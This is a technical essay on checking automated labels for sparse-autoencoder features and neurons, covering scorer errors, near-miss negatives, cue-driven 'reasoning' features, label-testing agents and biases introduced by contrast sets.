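When a label scores poorly against near-misses, the label may be wrong, the scorer may have misapplied it, or some of the supposed negatives may activate the feature. The overall score doesn't show which of these happened, but the individual errors usually do. In each invented case below, the test lists a text as inactive, but the scorer accepts it as matching the label.

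| Label | Text | Feature when the text is run | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word stop | "the bus stop" | Inactive | The label is too broad |
| Stop after don't or can't | "the bus stop" | Inactive | The scorer misapplied the label |
| Stop after don't or can't | "we can't stop" | Active | The text is not a negative |

Contaminated negatives are the easiest to rule out, because running the texts through the network takes no judgment. This check should come first, since a contaminated test makes good labels look worse than they are and may lead someone to rewrite them. It should use the same threshold and preceding text as the original measurements.

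A researcher can test the scorer without the network by writing a rule that anyone can verify, such as "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'", and sorting some texts by it. If the scorer can't reproduce the sorting when given the rule, its scores for labels of similar difficulty will not be reliable. It may, for instance, ignore the qualifications in a careful label and so rate it no higher than a crude one.

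Such a check is worth running because a label's score depends partly on the scorer. EleutherAI found that larger and smaller scorers gave the same labels different scores, and Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores. Scores from different scorers were correlated, so comparing labels is safer than relying on their absolute scores. In the fuzzing test, EleutherAI's scorer was very bad at spotting texts with the wrong words marked, even though the marks were random, and better labels probably would not have helped much.

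*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* swaps the language models that write and score the labels. For the 100 most important features in the ordinary GPT-2 SAE, the score against random negatives was 0.470 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, and 0.665 when they switched roles. The choice of models therefore matters, but the swap doesn't show whether Mistral writes better labels for these features or Qwen is better at applying them. Having both models score the same labels would separate the two explanations.

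If the negatives are clean and the scorer is competent, the remaining errors suggest a problem with the label. If careful readers disagree about whether a text fits the label, its wording is too vague, and a better scorer will not help.

Comparing a label's fuzzing and detection scores can show what the label leaves out. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. When "is" was marked in a sentence, the scorer correctly accepted the mark. Without marks, it rejected sentences on which the feature fired and accepted others, with similar verbs, on which it didn't. The label described the right words but was too vague about where they had to occur. A natural next step would be to show the explainer near-misses containing the same verbs.

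A label can also fail because the feature has no boundary that a short description could capture. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to separate such cases from mistakes by the explainer. The system collects labels from three explainers and scores from three metrics. A person then looks for pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily, sets aside features whose labels match the activating texts, and finally decides what went wrong with the rest. The explainer may have missed a pattern in the spelling or in the context, or the activating texts may have no coherent pattern at all. Because nobody can inspect every feature by hand, a classifier is trained on the person's first few decisions and applies them to the remaining features. In a case study, three experts used the system on 16,384 features.

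DECODE treats agreement among explainers as a sign that a label is reliable, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers can share a bias. Shared bias is a serious problem when labels are too broad. If three explainers are given the same ten texts ending in "don't stop", they may well all write "the word stop", and three metrics with random negatives would give that label a high score. The mistake belongs in DECODE's "missed context" category, but no one would have a reason to look for it. Including near-misses in the negatives for just one metric would make the scores disagree.

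## Writing inputs meant to break the label

A similarity search starts from the activating examples, so it returns the same near-misses whatever the draft label is. A more efficient way to test one particular label is to write texts on which it should fail. The label "the word stop" is too broad if the feature doesn't activate on "the bus stop", and "stop after don't" is too narrow if the feature activates on "can't stop".

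When Ma and colleagues set out to falsify labels in 2025, they looked for inactive sentences similar to the activating ones. A year later, George Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi worked with Zhongyuan Liang and Irene Chen on texts written against a specific claim, that certain SAE features represent reasoning. They describe the results in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

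### Candidates for a reasoning feature

Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) reported SAE features linked to reasoning. When they amplified these features, performance on reasoning-heavy benchmarks rose by 2.2% and the traces became 20.5% longer.

Ma's team suspected that many supposed reasoning features respond to cues, which are words or other surface properties that accompany a concept but are not the concept itself. Reasoning traces are full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that fires on "wait" will fire more on traces than on other text, even if it has nothing to do with reasoning.

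The team first chose candidates as earlier researchers had, by contrasting reasoning with ordinary text. One collection of reasoning texts, s1K, has detailed traces for 1,000 hard mathematics problems. The other, General Inquiry, has 6,000 questions on varied subjects with written-out reasoning. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection that is mostly web text. The team cut the texts to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in each one, and compared the averages using Cohen's d:

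d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / s.

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, so d = 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. The team kept the 100 features with the highest d in each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning collection). In the main configurations, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separate the two kinds of text fairly well.

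But mathematics problems and web pages differ in subject, tone and layout as well as in reasoning. The two reasoning collections also produced mostly different candidates. For the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features were on both lists. If the method were finding features for reasoning in general, the lists would probably overlap more.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

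Next, the team took the words that most activated each candidate and inserted them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three of the words at the beginning, scattering them through the text, or inserting phrases of two or three words. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token text. For each method, the team compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without, again using Cohen's d, and classified the feature by the method with the largest effect.

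The table combines the 14 main configurations, which have 1,400 candidates between them. A feature on both lists counts twice.

| Largest effect of inserting words | Team's classification | Share of all candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| d of 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 44% | 23–66% |
| d from 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 12% | 6–16% |
| d from 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 18% | 14–25% |
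| d below 0.2, or not significant | Context-dependent | 26% | 10–55% |

The first three rows for each configuration add up to the share of candidates that respond to inserted words. The study's headline range for this share, 45% to 90%, covers only the main 14 configurations, although the abstract gives it for all 22. In the other eight, which use three more models and two other ways of ranking candidates, the share ranges from 43% to 96%.

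The lower end of this scale is lenient. If activations followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.2 would mean that a text with insertions had a higher activation than a text without them only 56% of the time. An effect this small shows only that the inserted words make some difference, and the feature may respond to much else. Chance is a lesser concern, even though the team kept the best of eight attempts, because with 500 texts in each group a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero.

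For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the team also compared activation sizes. The mean was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertions and 558 on reasoning text, and the team describes the last two as parity. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the insertions closed just over a third of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. A few features with very high activations probably dominate the means.

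### Counterexamples written by a language model

Features that didn't respond to inserted words might still respond to a style or a sentence pattern. To test this, the team gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top words and a few strongly activating traces, with the activations marked. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. In each round, it then wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning. It also wrote five paraphrases of activating traces, which were meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording.

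The team treats the feature as a detector of reasoning. It counts a text as a false positive if the text activates the feature but contains no reasoning, and it counts a paraphrased reasoning trace as a false negative if the trace doesn't activate the feature. The false negatives are near-misses because they mean almost the same thing as examples that do activate it.

Let M be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if its activation exceeded 0.5M, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation stayed below 0.05M. Anything in between counted as neither. The search ended when Gemini had found three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then reviewed the evidence and gave a verdict on the feature.

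The team tested 248 of the 364 context-dependent features in the main configurations, at most 20 per configuration. Gemini classified all 248 as not tracking reasoning, 236 of them with high confidence. It classified all 126 features tested in the other eight configurations the same way.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature fires on "I" in "First, I need to", and it activates strongly on a text about someone who has to catch their breath after running from the subway. Another fires on nouns like "process" and "topic", including in a passage about an editor who circles an awkward sentence in red. Such texts also suggest better labels, though the study doesn't include detection scores for the new labels.

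Other examples are doubtful because they contain reasoning when they are supposed to have none. In one, the writer is assembling a bookshelf and looks for pre-drilled holes to determine which board goes at the bottom. A feature that tracked reasoning should fire on that text.

Some paraphrases have the opposite fault and remove the reasoning itself. In one example, the original trace plans an answer about AI ethics by considering where problems could arise, but the paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest during data collection. A reasoning feature could rightly be inactive on that paraphrase. A paraphrase about a girl who has seven stickers and gives away four is a fairer test because it keeps the subtraction and drops only the first-person narration.

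### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma's team also proves a theorem that gives a reason to expect cue features. It shows that an SAE limited to few features can easily keep something that is the same in every reasoning trace, but loses most of what varies from trace to trace.

The theorem models the network's internal activity on a trace as

h = a v₁ + b g.

The direction v₁ stands for a cue such as "wait", which has the same strength a in every trace. The term g stands for everything that varies, such as the phrasing and how the argument divides into steps, and b sets its strength. The theorem assumes that g follows a normal distribution spread evenly over n directions, with an average squared length of one. It also assumes that the SAE already has a feature for v₁ and for each of the n directions, all at right angles to one another. Without a sparsity penalty, the SAE could therefore reproduce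 h perfectly.

With the usual penalty of weight λ, the best solution moves every value towards zero by λ/2, and any value smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. The cue loses only λ/2 of its strength. The varied part has a typical size of b/√n in each direction, so when n is large, nearly all of it falls below the cut-off. On average, the squared length that survives is at most

b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

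For example, if a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the cue keeps 75% of its strength. With the same values, the exact formula in the proof shows that about 15% of the varied part's squared length survives if that part spreads over 16 directions, and 0.2% if it spreads over 100. The team proves a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that g spreads evenly. If all reasoning traces shared a direction, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore explains why SAEs would favour cues if reasoning has no such direction, but it cannot show that reasoning lacks one. It also takes the SAE's directions as given, whereas a real SAE learns them. The theorem should be read only as motivation for the experiments, which is how the team presents it.

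### Do three counterexamples sink a label?

If the label "reasoning" means that the feature fires on all reasoning text and nothing else, one counterexample refutes it. Few labels would meet that standard, so asking how often the label fails to match the feature's firing is more useful.

Reaching three counterexamples of each kind is weak evidence about this, because a fairly good reasoning feature could easily fail the test. Suppose a feature responds wrongly to 10% of the texts that Gemini writes. Ten rounds produce 50 paraphrases, and the chance that at least three of them are false negatives is 89%.

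The speed of the failures is better evidence. Of the 153 features for which the team gives figures, 75% reached the quota within two rounds, when Gemini had written at most ten texts of each kind. If a feature went wrong independently on 10% of texts, it would have about a 0.5% chance of failing so quickly, so most of these features must have gone wrong on much more than 10%. But Gemini wrote the texts to cause errors, so the results don't show how often the features go wrong on ordinary text.

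A more serious weakness is that none of the experiments includes a control in which the procedure is applied to features whose meaning is uncontested, such as one that fires on French. The inserted words are, by design, the ones that activate a feature most. Inserting "nous" and "avec" into an English text would probably activate a French feature too, and Gemini could probably activate it with English sentences full of French loanwords. The results for reasoning features would mean little if the procedure also rejected most features like this one, but would be much more persuasive if it accepted most of them.

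The team also amplified three candidates in Gemma 3 12B to see whether the model reasoned better. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% for one feature, 20.2% for another and 33.3% for the third. The first two results are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the amplification may simply have disrupted the model's output.

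This doesn't refute Galichin and colleagues, who selected their features differently, by activation on words associated with reasoning. But their improvement on benchmarks doesn't prove that the features represent reasoning. Ma's team points out that amplifying a feature for "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often and then reconsider its answer, even if the feature doesn't represent any reasoning.

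The team limits its conclusion to individual features chosen by contrast and does not rule out features that respond partly to cues and partly to reasoning, or reasoning spread across many features. The excerpts are also only 64 tokens long, so the method would probably miss a feature that responds to an argument developed over a whole page.

### Agents that test their own labels

Ma's team tested one claim about many features, whereas other researchers have built agents to find the right label for each feature. These agents are language models that choose and run their own tests. *SAGE* (2025) uses one language model to propose labels, a second to write texts that test them, a third to examine the resulting activations, and a fourth to accept, reject or refine each label.

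In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent write 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched texts that should not. The first label for one feature was about understanding technology and troubleshooting, but after several tests the agent found that the feature depended on informal French.

A refined label ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the refining, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because up to four refined labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

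Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with human experts and with EleutherAI's Delphi, which writes a label in one step. They had already checked 50 Delphi labels by hand and found 19 inadequate, including seven that were too broad or too narrow. Their agent, which uses Claude Haiku 4.5, can write texts that should activate the feature and texts that should not. It can also write contrastive pairs, in which only the element named in the label changes, and break tests, which are edge cases meant to prove the label wrong. For one feature, which responds to recorded evidence, the agent tried sentences about music videos and found that the word "video" alone did not activate it.

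The experts could write their own test prompts and amplify features to see the effect. The table shows average percentage scores for 27 features.

| Source of label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The agent did no better than Delphi, although it cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 features, and the experts had the best label for one. This was partly because the agent used its tests poorly. For one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four different theories, then reworded its label 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%, without testing anything else. In several runs it found the right label and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried several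 labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

### The "so far" feature

The experts' low scores are the most surprising result. They come almost entirely from detection and fuzzing, since the embedding scores are nearly equal. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were better and that the scorer penalised those labels for including accurate qualifications.

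The clearest example is a feature that Delphi labelled "The phrase 'so far'". The expert's label also included "thus far" and "to date", and it specified which word in each phrase activates the feature. Delphi's label scored 97.5% on detection, and the expert's scored 59%.

The scorer almost certainly misapplied the expert's label. Every text that contains "so far" fits both labels, so at least as many activating texts should fit the expert's label as the other one. The expert's label could score lower only if inactive texts contained "thus far" or "to date". In a test with equal numbers of activating and inactive texts, scoring 38.5 points lower would require 77% of the inactive texts to contain one of those phrases, which is practically impossible in a random sample.

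This supports the complaint about the scorer, but the qualifications may not have been the problem. The expert's label describes which word activates the feature, while detection requires judging a whole text. This mismatch may have confused Claude Haiku 4.5. Rewording the label as "texts containing 'so far', 'thus far' or 'to date'" and scoring it again would help show which explanation is right. Finding texts with each phrase by keyword search and running them through the network could check the label's accuracy without a scorer.

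A break test would also be useful here, such as "The station is so far away", which contains the phrase but is about distance, not time. If the feature is inactive on this sentence, both labels are too broad, and adding "meaning until now" would make them more accurate. That change would barely raise a label's score on a detection test with random negatives.

The other examples are weaker. An expert described one feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this label scored 30.5% on detection. A scorer that was guessing would be right about half the time, so a score this low suggests the label matched the wrong texts, although Parkhamchuk and Payne say it was accurate in manual tests. For another feature, the expert wrote that it predicts a next word related to applications. That label scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's. The expert's label may well be correct,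 but it describes the feature's effect, and detection measures only how well a label predicts what activates the feature.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also see the experts' scores as weak evidence of a ceiling, meaning that poor SAE features keep any label from scoring much higher. The two arguments don't fit together well, because if the scorer misapplies the experts' labels, the labels' low scores are little evidence about the features. And since the script beat both automated methods, neither method can have reached a ceiling.

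### Similar texts that fail to activate

Break tests look for a difference between texts that affects the feature's activation. But a feature can also fail to fire on a new text that has everything its activating examples seem to share. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* defines a feature's sensitivity as the share of texts similar to its activating examples that also activate it.

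To measure sensitivity, the researchers showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating excerpts for each feature and asked for ten similar texts. They left out the label so that a bad label couldn't make the feature look insensitive. In early trials, including an automatically generated label had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

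They tested an SAE with about a million features, built for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance can't explain the 23.

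To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, the researchers had people compare them with real activating examples without knowing which were which. The annotators rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million features, compared with 0.92–0.94 for those with about 65,000. The true averages may be lower, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that often stopped firing on shortened examples. This removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest.

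Texts like these meet the definition of a near-miss, but an explainer would probably invent an answer if asked how they differ from the activating examples. It would be better to keep the label simple and record the feature's sensitivity beside it, so an overseer knows how often the feature may fail to activate on text the label describes.

Low sensitivity also complicates the paraphrase test for reasoning features. A feature that is sometimes inactive on texts with all its usual cues may be inactive on a paraphrase for reasons unrelated to the words Gemini changed. A second set of paraphrases that kept the cue words would provide a baseline. The feature would have to fail much less often on that set for its failures on the first set to be good evidence that it depends on the cues.

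## Checking whether the near-misses biased the label

Near-misses can bias a label even if none of them activates the feature. They rule out only some wrong labels, and the explainer picks from the labels that remain. Two teams that use different near-misses for the same feature can therefore arrive at different labels without either making a mistake.

### Three attributes and eight rules

Suppose a feature fires on French questions, whatever their subject. The researchers don't know this, and all their activating examples happen to be French questions about money. Suppose also that texts differ in only three ways (whether they are in French, whether they ask a question and whether they are about money) and that a rule can only list attributes a text must have. There are 2³ = 8 such rules, and all of them fit the activating examples.

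One team uses English questions about money as its near-misses, and another uses French statements about money. The feature is inactive on both, so each team can discard every rule that its near-misses satisfy.

| Rule: the feature fires on | With English questions about money | With French statements about money | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| French text | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
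| Questions | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Text about money | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| French questions | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| French text about money | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Questions about money | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| French questions about money | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Each team has four rules left. If explainers favour short labels, the team with English foils gets "French text" and the team with French foils gets "questions". Each label fits everything its explainer saw, but both are too broad. Combining the foils leaves "French questions" and "French questions about money". These two labels differ only on French questions that aren't about money, which activate the feature, so no near-miss can distinguish them. That requires a new activating example, such as a French question about football.

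*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) uses the term "version space" for the set of rules consistent with the data so far. Mitchell's algorithm eliminates the rules that conflict with each new example, as the two teams did here. For the team with English foils, the version space runs from the most general rule, "French text", to the most specific, "French questions about money". An explainer usually reports one rule from this range, so a reader can't tell how wide the range was. Adding "tested only on questions about money" to the label would help readers judge this.

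The number of rules is small only because each rule has to be a list of required attributes. Without that restriction, three yes-or-no attributes give eight kinds of text and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, one for each choice of which kinds activate the feature. Testing one kind of text halves the number of rules that fit, so 128 would fit the activating examples and 32 would remain after both sets of foils. Those 32 cover every possible combination of answers for the five untested kinds. The evidence therefore supports no conclusion about new kinds of text unless the explainer is more likely to choose some rules than others, and nobody has written down which rules a language model is more likely to choose. Strict elimination can also discard the correct rule because of a single mislabelled negative.

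### Missing conditions, stray cues and untested edges

The label "French text" leaves out the requirement that the text be a question, because every foil was also a question. Contrastive prompts encourage this mistake by instructing the explainer to describe what separates two groups.

People can also succeed at a contrastive test without knowing what a feature detects. In an established test for image features, participants see some images that strongly activate a feature and some that barely do, then choose which of two new images activates it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a trial in which the barely activating images make it obvious that the feature isn't a corn detector. Participants can solve the trial by grouping similar images, even though it is hard to say what the feature detects. An explainer in the same position might write a label that amounts to "not corn".

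Another mistake is to name a cue that divides the two groups by chance but has no effect on the feature. This is more likely with few texts. If an irrelevant property is equally likely to be present or absent in each text, it will separate three activating texts from three inactive ones 1 time in 32, so about 31 of a thousand such properties would do so. With 15 activating and 5 inactive texts, the numbers in Delphi's documented example, the chance falls to 1 in 524,288.

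More examples don't help if the cue comes from how they were collected. Suppose the activating texts come from web forums and a language model wrote all the near-misses. Misspellings may then separate the two groups perfectly, however many texts there are. The label "informal writing" would answer the question in the explainer's prompt without necessarily describing the feature. Kitcher and Salmon raised a similar problem when they complained that almost anything could count as an explanation. The cue can also come from the activating examples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* traced a supposed reasoning feature to words such as "category" and "accurately".

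A near-miss may also come from an arbitrary gap in the feature, such as one caused by the feature absorption that Kim and colleagues describe. If a mathematics feature is inactive on algebra for this reason, an explainer might wrongly conclude that the feature responds only to mathematics with practical uses.

Near-misses can also make one boundary of a label exact while leaving another untested, as features for letters show. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) searched each of 36 SAEs for the feature that best covered the tokens beginning with each letter of the alphabet. The feature matched the letter closely in only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs. In 55%, it covered almost all the tokens beginning with the letter (a median of 97%) but about 2.7 times as many tokens in total. In the extra tokens, the letter appeared near the start.

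Suppose the explainer for such a feature is given "bank" and "bridge" as activating examples and "window" and "house" as inactive ones. The label could be "starts with b", "has b among the first two letters", "has b among the first three letters" or "contains b". Adding "club" as an inactive near-miss rules out "contains b" but leaves the other three. If the feature fires on "abrupt", "starts with b" is too narrow, but no near-miss could have shown this because near-misses are inactive.

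The paper recommends scoring explanations on the model's whole vocabulary, which would catch this error. This is practical for features of single tokens but not for features of whole sentences, because there are too many sentences to list. The paper also found that whether a letter's tokens activated the feature depended on their language, so words from other languages would be useful foils.

### Exaggerated differences

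People who learn a category by contrasting it with another tend to remember it as more extreme than it was. Davis and Love (2008), in *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition*, taught students four categories of rectangles, which varied in height and in the position of a vertical line. Neighbouring categories had averages 6 mm apart on one of these two dimensions. Some students only chose between categories that differed on a single dimension. When they later reconstructed the average member of each category, they placed it 1.74 mm too far from the contrasting category on that dimension, more than a quarter of the distance between the two averages. On the other dimension, they erred by 0.74 mm in the opposite direction.

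Davis and Love attribute the exaggeration to learning from errors. Their model stores a central point for each category. When a rectangle from one category is too close to the other category's central point, the model moves that point away from the rectangle. After enough trials, the two points are further apart than the true averages. Their 2010 follow-up, *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options*, reports that changing only the options people chose between produced similar distortions for energy sources and political categories.

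The distortion can also spread to traits unrelated to the contrast. In *Contrast Categories Elicit Illusory Correlations When Learning Social Groups* (Levering, Mross and colleagues, 2023), 147 students learned which of two residence halls other students belonged to. Each profile card gave academic, athletic and social scores from 0 to 10, and one of these traits decided the hall. Residents of Mydro Hall always averaged 5.00 on the deciding trait, while residents of the other hall averaged either 1.80 or 8.20. Participants remembered Mydro's average as 5.80 when the other hall scored lower and 4.27 when it scored higher.

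When the academic score decided the hall, participants also misremembered Mydro's social score. They recalled a score of 4.11 if the other hall was less academic and 6.92 if it was more academic, although the average social score was 5.00 in both halls. They presumably assumed that studious people are less sociable.

These experiments tested people, and language models may not exaggerate in the same way, but the results suggest what to look for. A feature for mild annoyance might get the label "rage" if its foils are all calm, and "slight irritation" if they are all furious. An explainer might also add "swearing" because it associates swearing with rage, even if the foils contain as much swearing as the texts that activate the feature. To check for exaggeration, a researcher can write texts that range from calm to furious and see which ones activate the feature.

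Near-misses may encourage more exaggeration than distant foils do. Levering and colleagues cite earlier research in which contrast effects weakened as the categories moved further apart. Mixing foils may reduce the exaggeration but also spread it across dimensions. When Davis and Love alternated contrasts between the two dimensions, the average shift was only 0.91 mm, but it affected both dimensions.

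### When the dataset supplies the contrast

A label can depend on an accidental contrast even if the explainer sees no foils, because the most activating texts are only the most activating in one collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In online novels, they were about characters pulling out documents, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

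Each collection suggests a clear label, but the labels are unrelated. To see how common this was, the team collected about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random or contained a neuron's top examples. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the random ones. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

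The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of sentences that most activated random directions in BERT's internal space, so a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a direction has any single meaning. Part of the team's explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of the space, where neighbouring sentences tend to resemble each other. For that reason alone, the top ten sentences from one dataset will often look coherent, and those from another dataset come from a different region.

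Some patterns held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words that became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. They found such a trend for 27.0% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one of the two Wikipedia datasets. Only 5.9% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in both datasets, but that is about twice the share expected if the datasets were unrelated.

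Near-misses from a single dataset can make a misleading label more convincing. If a researcher takes both activating and inactive texts from Quora, the label for neuron 221 might narrow from "songs" to "questions about what a song means". The new label would then separate activating from inactive Quora questions well but still fail on Wikipedia text.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its results may avoid the illusion. The neurons it studies predict a particular next token, so they should behave more consistently than other neurons, and their top examples come from at least two parts of the Pile. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation only in one kind of text. Two sources may also be too few, since neuron 221 showed a third pattern in a third dataset.

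SAE features may suffer less from this problem than BERT's neurons, because researchers train SAEs to separate patterns that neurons mix together. But *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), which studies both neurons and SAE features, lists inconsistent descriptions from different datasets among the pitfalls of labelling features from inputs alone.

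### Comparing labels from different foil families

The most direct check for bias is to write several labels for the same feature, each using a different family of near-misses, and test each label on families not used to write it. A family is a group of near-misses that resemble the activating texts in the same way, for example by sharing a word.

The table applies this check to the neuron that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop". All the labels and numbers are invented. Each percentage is the share of inactive texts that a scorer correctly rejects using that label. "Seen" means the explainer saw other texts from the same family.

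| Foils shown to explainer | Label | Same word ("the bus stop") | Same negation ("can't sleep") | Same meaning ("couldn't quit") | Words apart ("can't find the bus stop") | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | A verb after don't or can't | 97% (seen) | 3% | 95% | 2% | 96% |
| Same negation | The word stop | 2% | 98% (seen) | 97% | 1% | 99% |
| Same meaning | The word stop | 2% | 98% | 97% (seen) | 1% | 99% |
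| All three | Stop right after don't or can't | 96% (seen) | 97% (seen) | 98% (seen) | 94% | 99% |

Every label does well on random texts and on the families its explainer saw, so those scores alone would hide the errors. Low scores on the other families show what a label is missing. "A verb after don't or can't" fails on "can't sleep" because it leaves out the word "stop". Two explainers with different foils agree on "the word stop" because neither saw an inactive text containing that word. The explainer in the last row saw three families, so only the "words apart" family and the random texts test its label independently. Researchers should withhold at least one family from the explainer until it has written its label.

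Small differences between families may be due to chance. With 50 texts in each, scores of 90% and 80% differ by only 1.4 standard errors.

When two labels are worded differently, it helps to compare the texts they accept. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) similarly compares the sets of neurons that its method selects on different datasets. It uses the Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the share of all selected items that appear in both sets. A value near zero suggests that the method has found something specific to each dataset.

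In the earlier invented collection of a million excerpts, "the word stop" matches 5,000. Suppose "a verb after don't or can't" matches 30,000, and the only excerpts both labels match are the 300 that activate the neuron. Their similarity is 300/34,700, or less than 1%, even though both labels match every activating excerpt.

Explainers can also vary between runs, so disagreement between families is weak evidence of bias unless labels written with the same family agree more closely. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* measures this background variation by repeating its procedure at least five times on resampled data.

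Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how much a label can vary by chance. They focus on vision models and treat labelling as a choice from a fixed list C of concepts. The method picks the concept that best matches the neuron on a random sample D of inputs. If accuracy is the measure of a match, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured accuracy is within

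r = √[ln(2|C|/δ) / (2|D|)]

of its true accuracy. The chosen concept is then at most 2r less accurate than the best one on the list. With 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, 2r is 0.33 for 200 inputs and 0.03 for 20,000.

Yan and colleagues also resample the inputs many times to produce a set of candidate concepts that has a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. The set is rather like a version space that tolerates noise. It would be more informative than a single label because it shows which alternatives the data have not ruled out.

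But these guarantees apply only to inputs from the same source as the sample. If a researcher resampled 200 English questions about money, every resample would contain only English questions about money, so the label "French text" would look perfectly stable. Researchers can use resampling to detect that they have too few foils, but they need foils from a different family to detect that the original ones are all of the wrong kind.

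### Keeping the foils from deciding the result

Random negatives help keep the general subject in the label, but a handful of them can rule out few labels. If 2% of a collection is in French, five random texts have about a 10% chance of including any French, and only a French text can rule out the label "French text". A scoring set can include hundreds of random negatives, which are more likely to expose an error that nobody anticipated.

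Researchers should not use the same embedding model to choose the foils for both writing and scoring the label. Suppose the model gives nearly identical embeddings to a lie and an honest mistake about the same topic. Searches with it may then return many texts on that topic but few that help distinguish lies from mistakes, and the scoring set will have the same gap as the prompt. Researchers could instead choose the writing foils by meaning and the scoring foils by shared words, similar features or small edits.

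*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. This keeps a label from scoring well just because the same passages appear in both sets. The study also chooses its harder negatives through similar features, which avoids any bias from searching both sets with an embedding model. Separate articles alone would not correct that bias.

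*Capability ≠ Interpretability* includes a control that could show how much the foils contribute by themselves. It replaces the strongly activating images in the image test with ones that carry little or no information about the feature. If the test measures only how well people understand the feature, their accuracy should be no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The equivalent check for labels is to give the explainer the usual near-misses but replace the activating texts with random ones. If the resulting label still separates new activating texts from new near-misses, the explainer can do well on this test by using the near-misses, without seeing the activating texts. A high score would then be poor evidence that an explainer had identified what activates the feature.

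In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, a language model reads the label and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, so the test doesn't depend on a fixed set of foils. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five texts than on the neutral ones. This test is too lenient to detect most foil bias. If only 40% of the texts that fit a label activate the feature and the neutral ones never do, the label will still pass 92% of the time. Counting how many of the first five texts activate the feature would be stricter.

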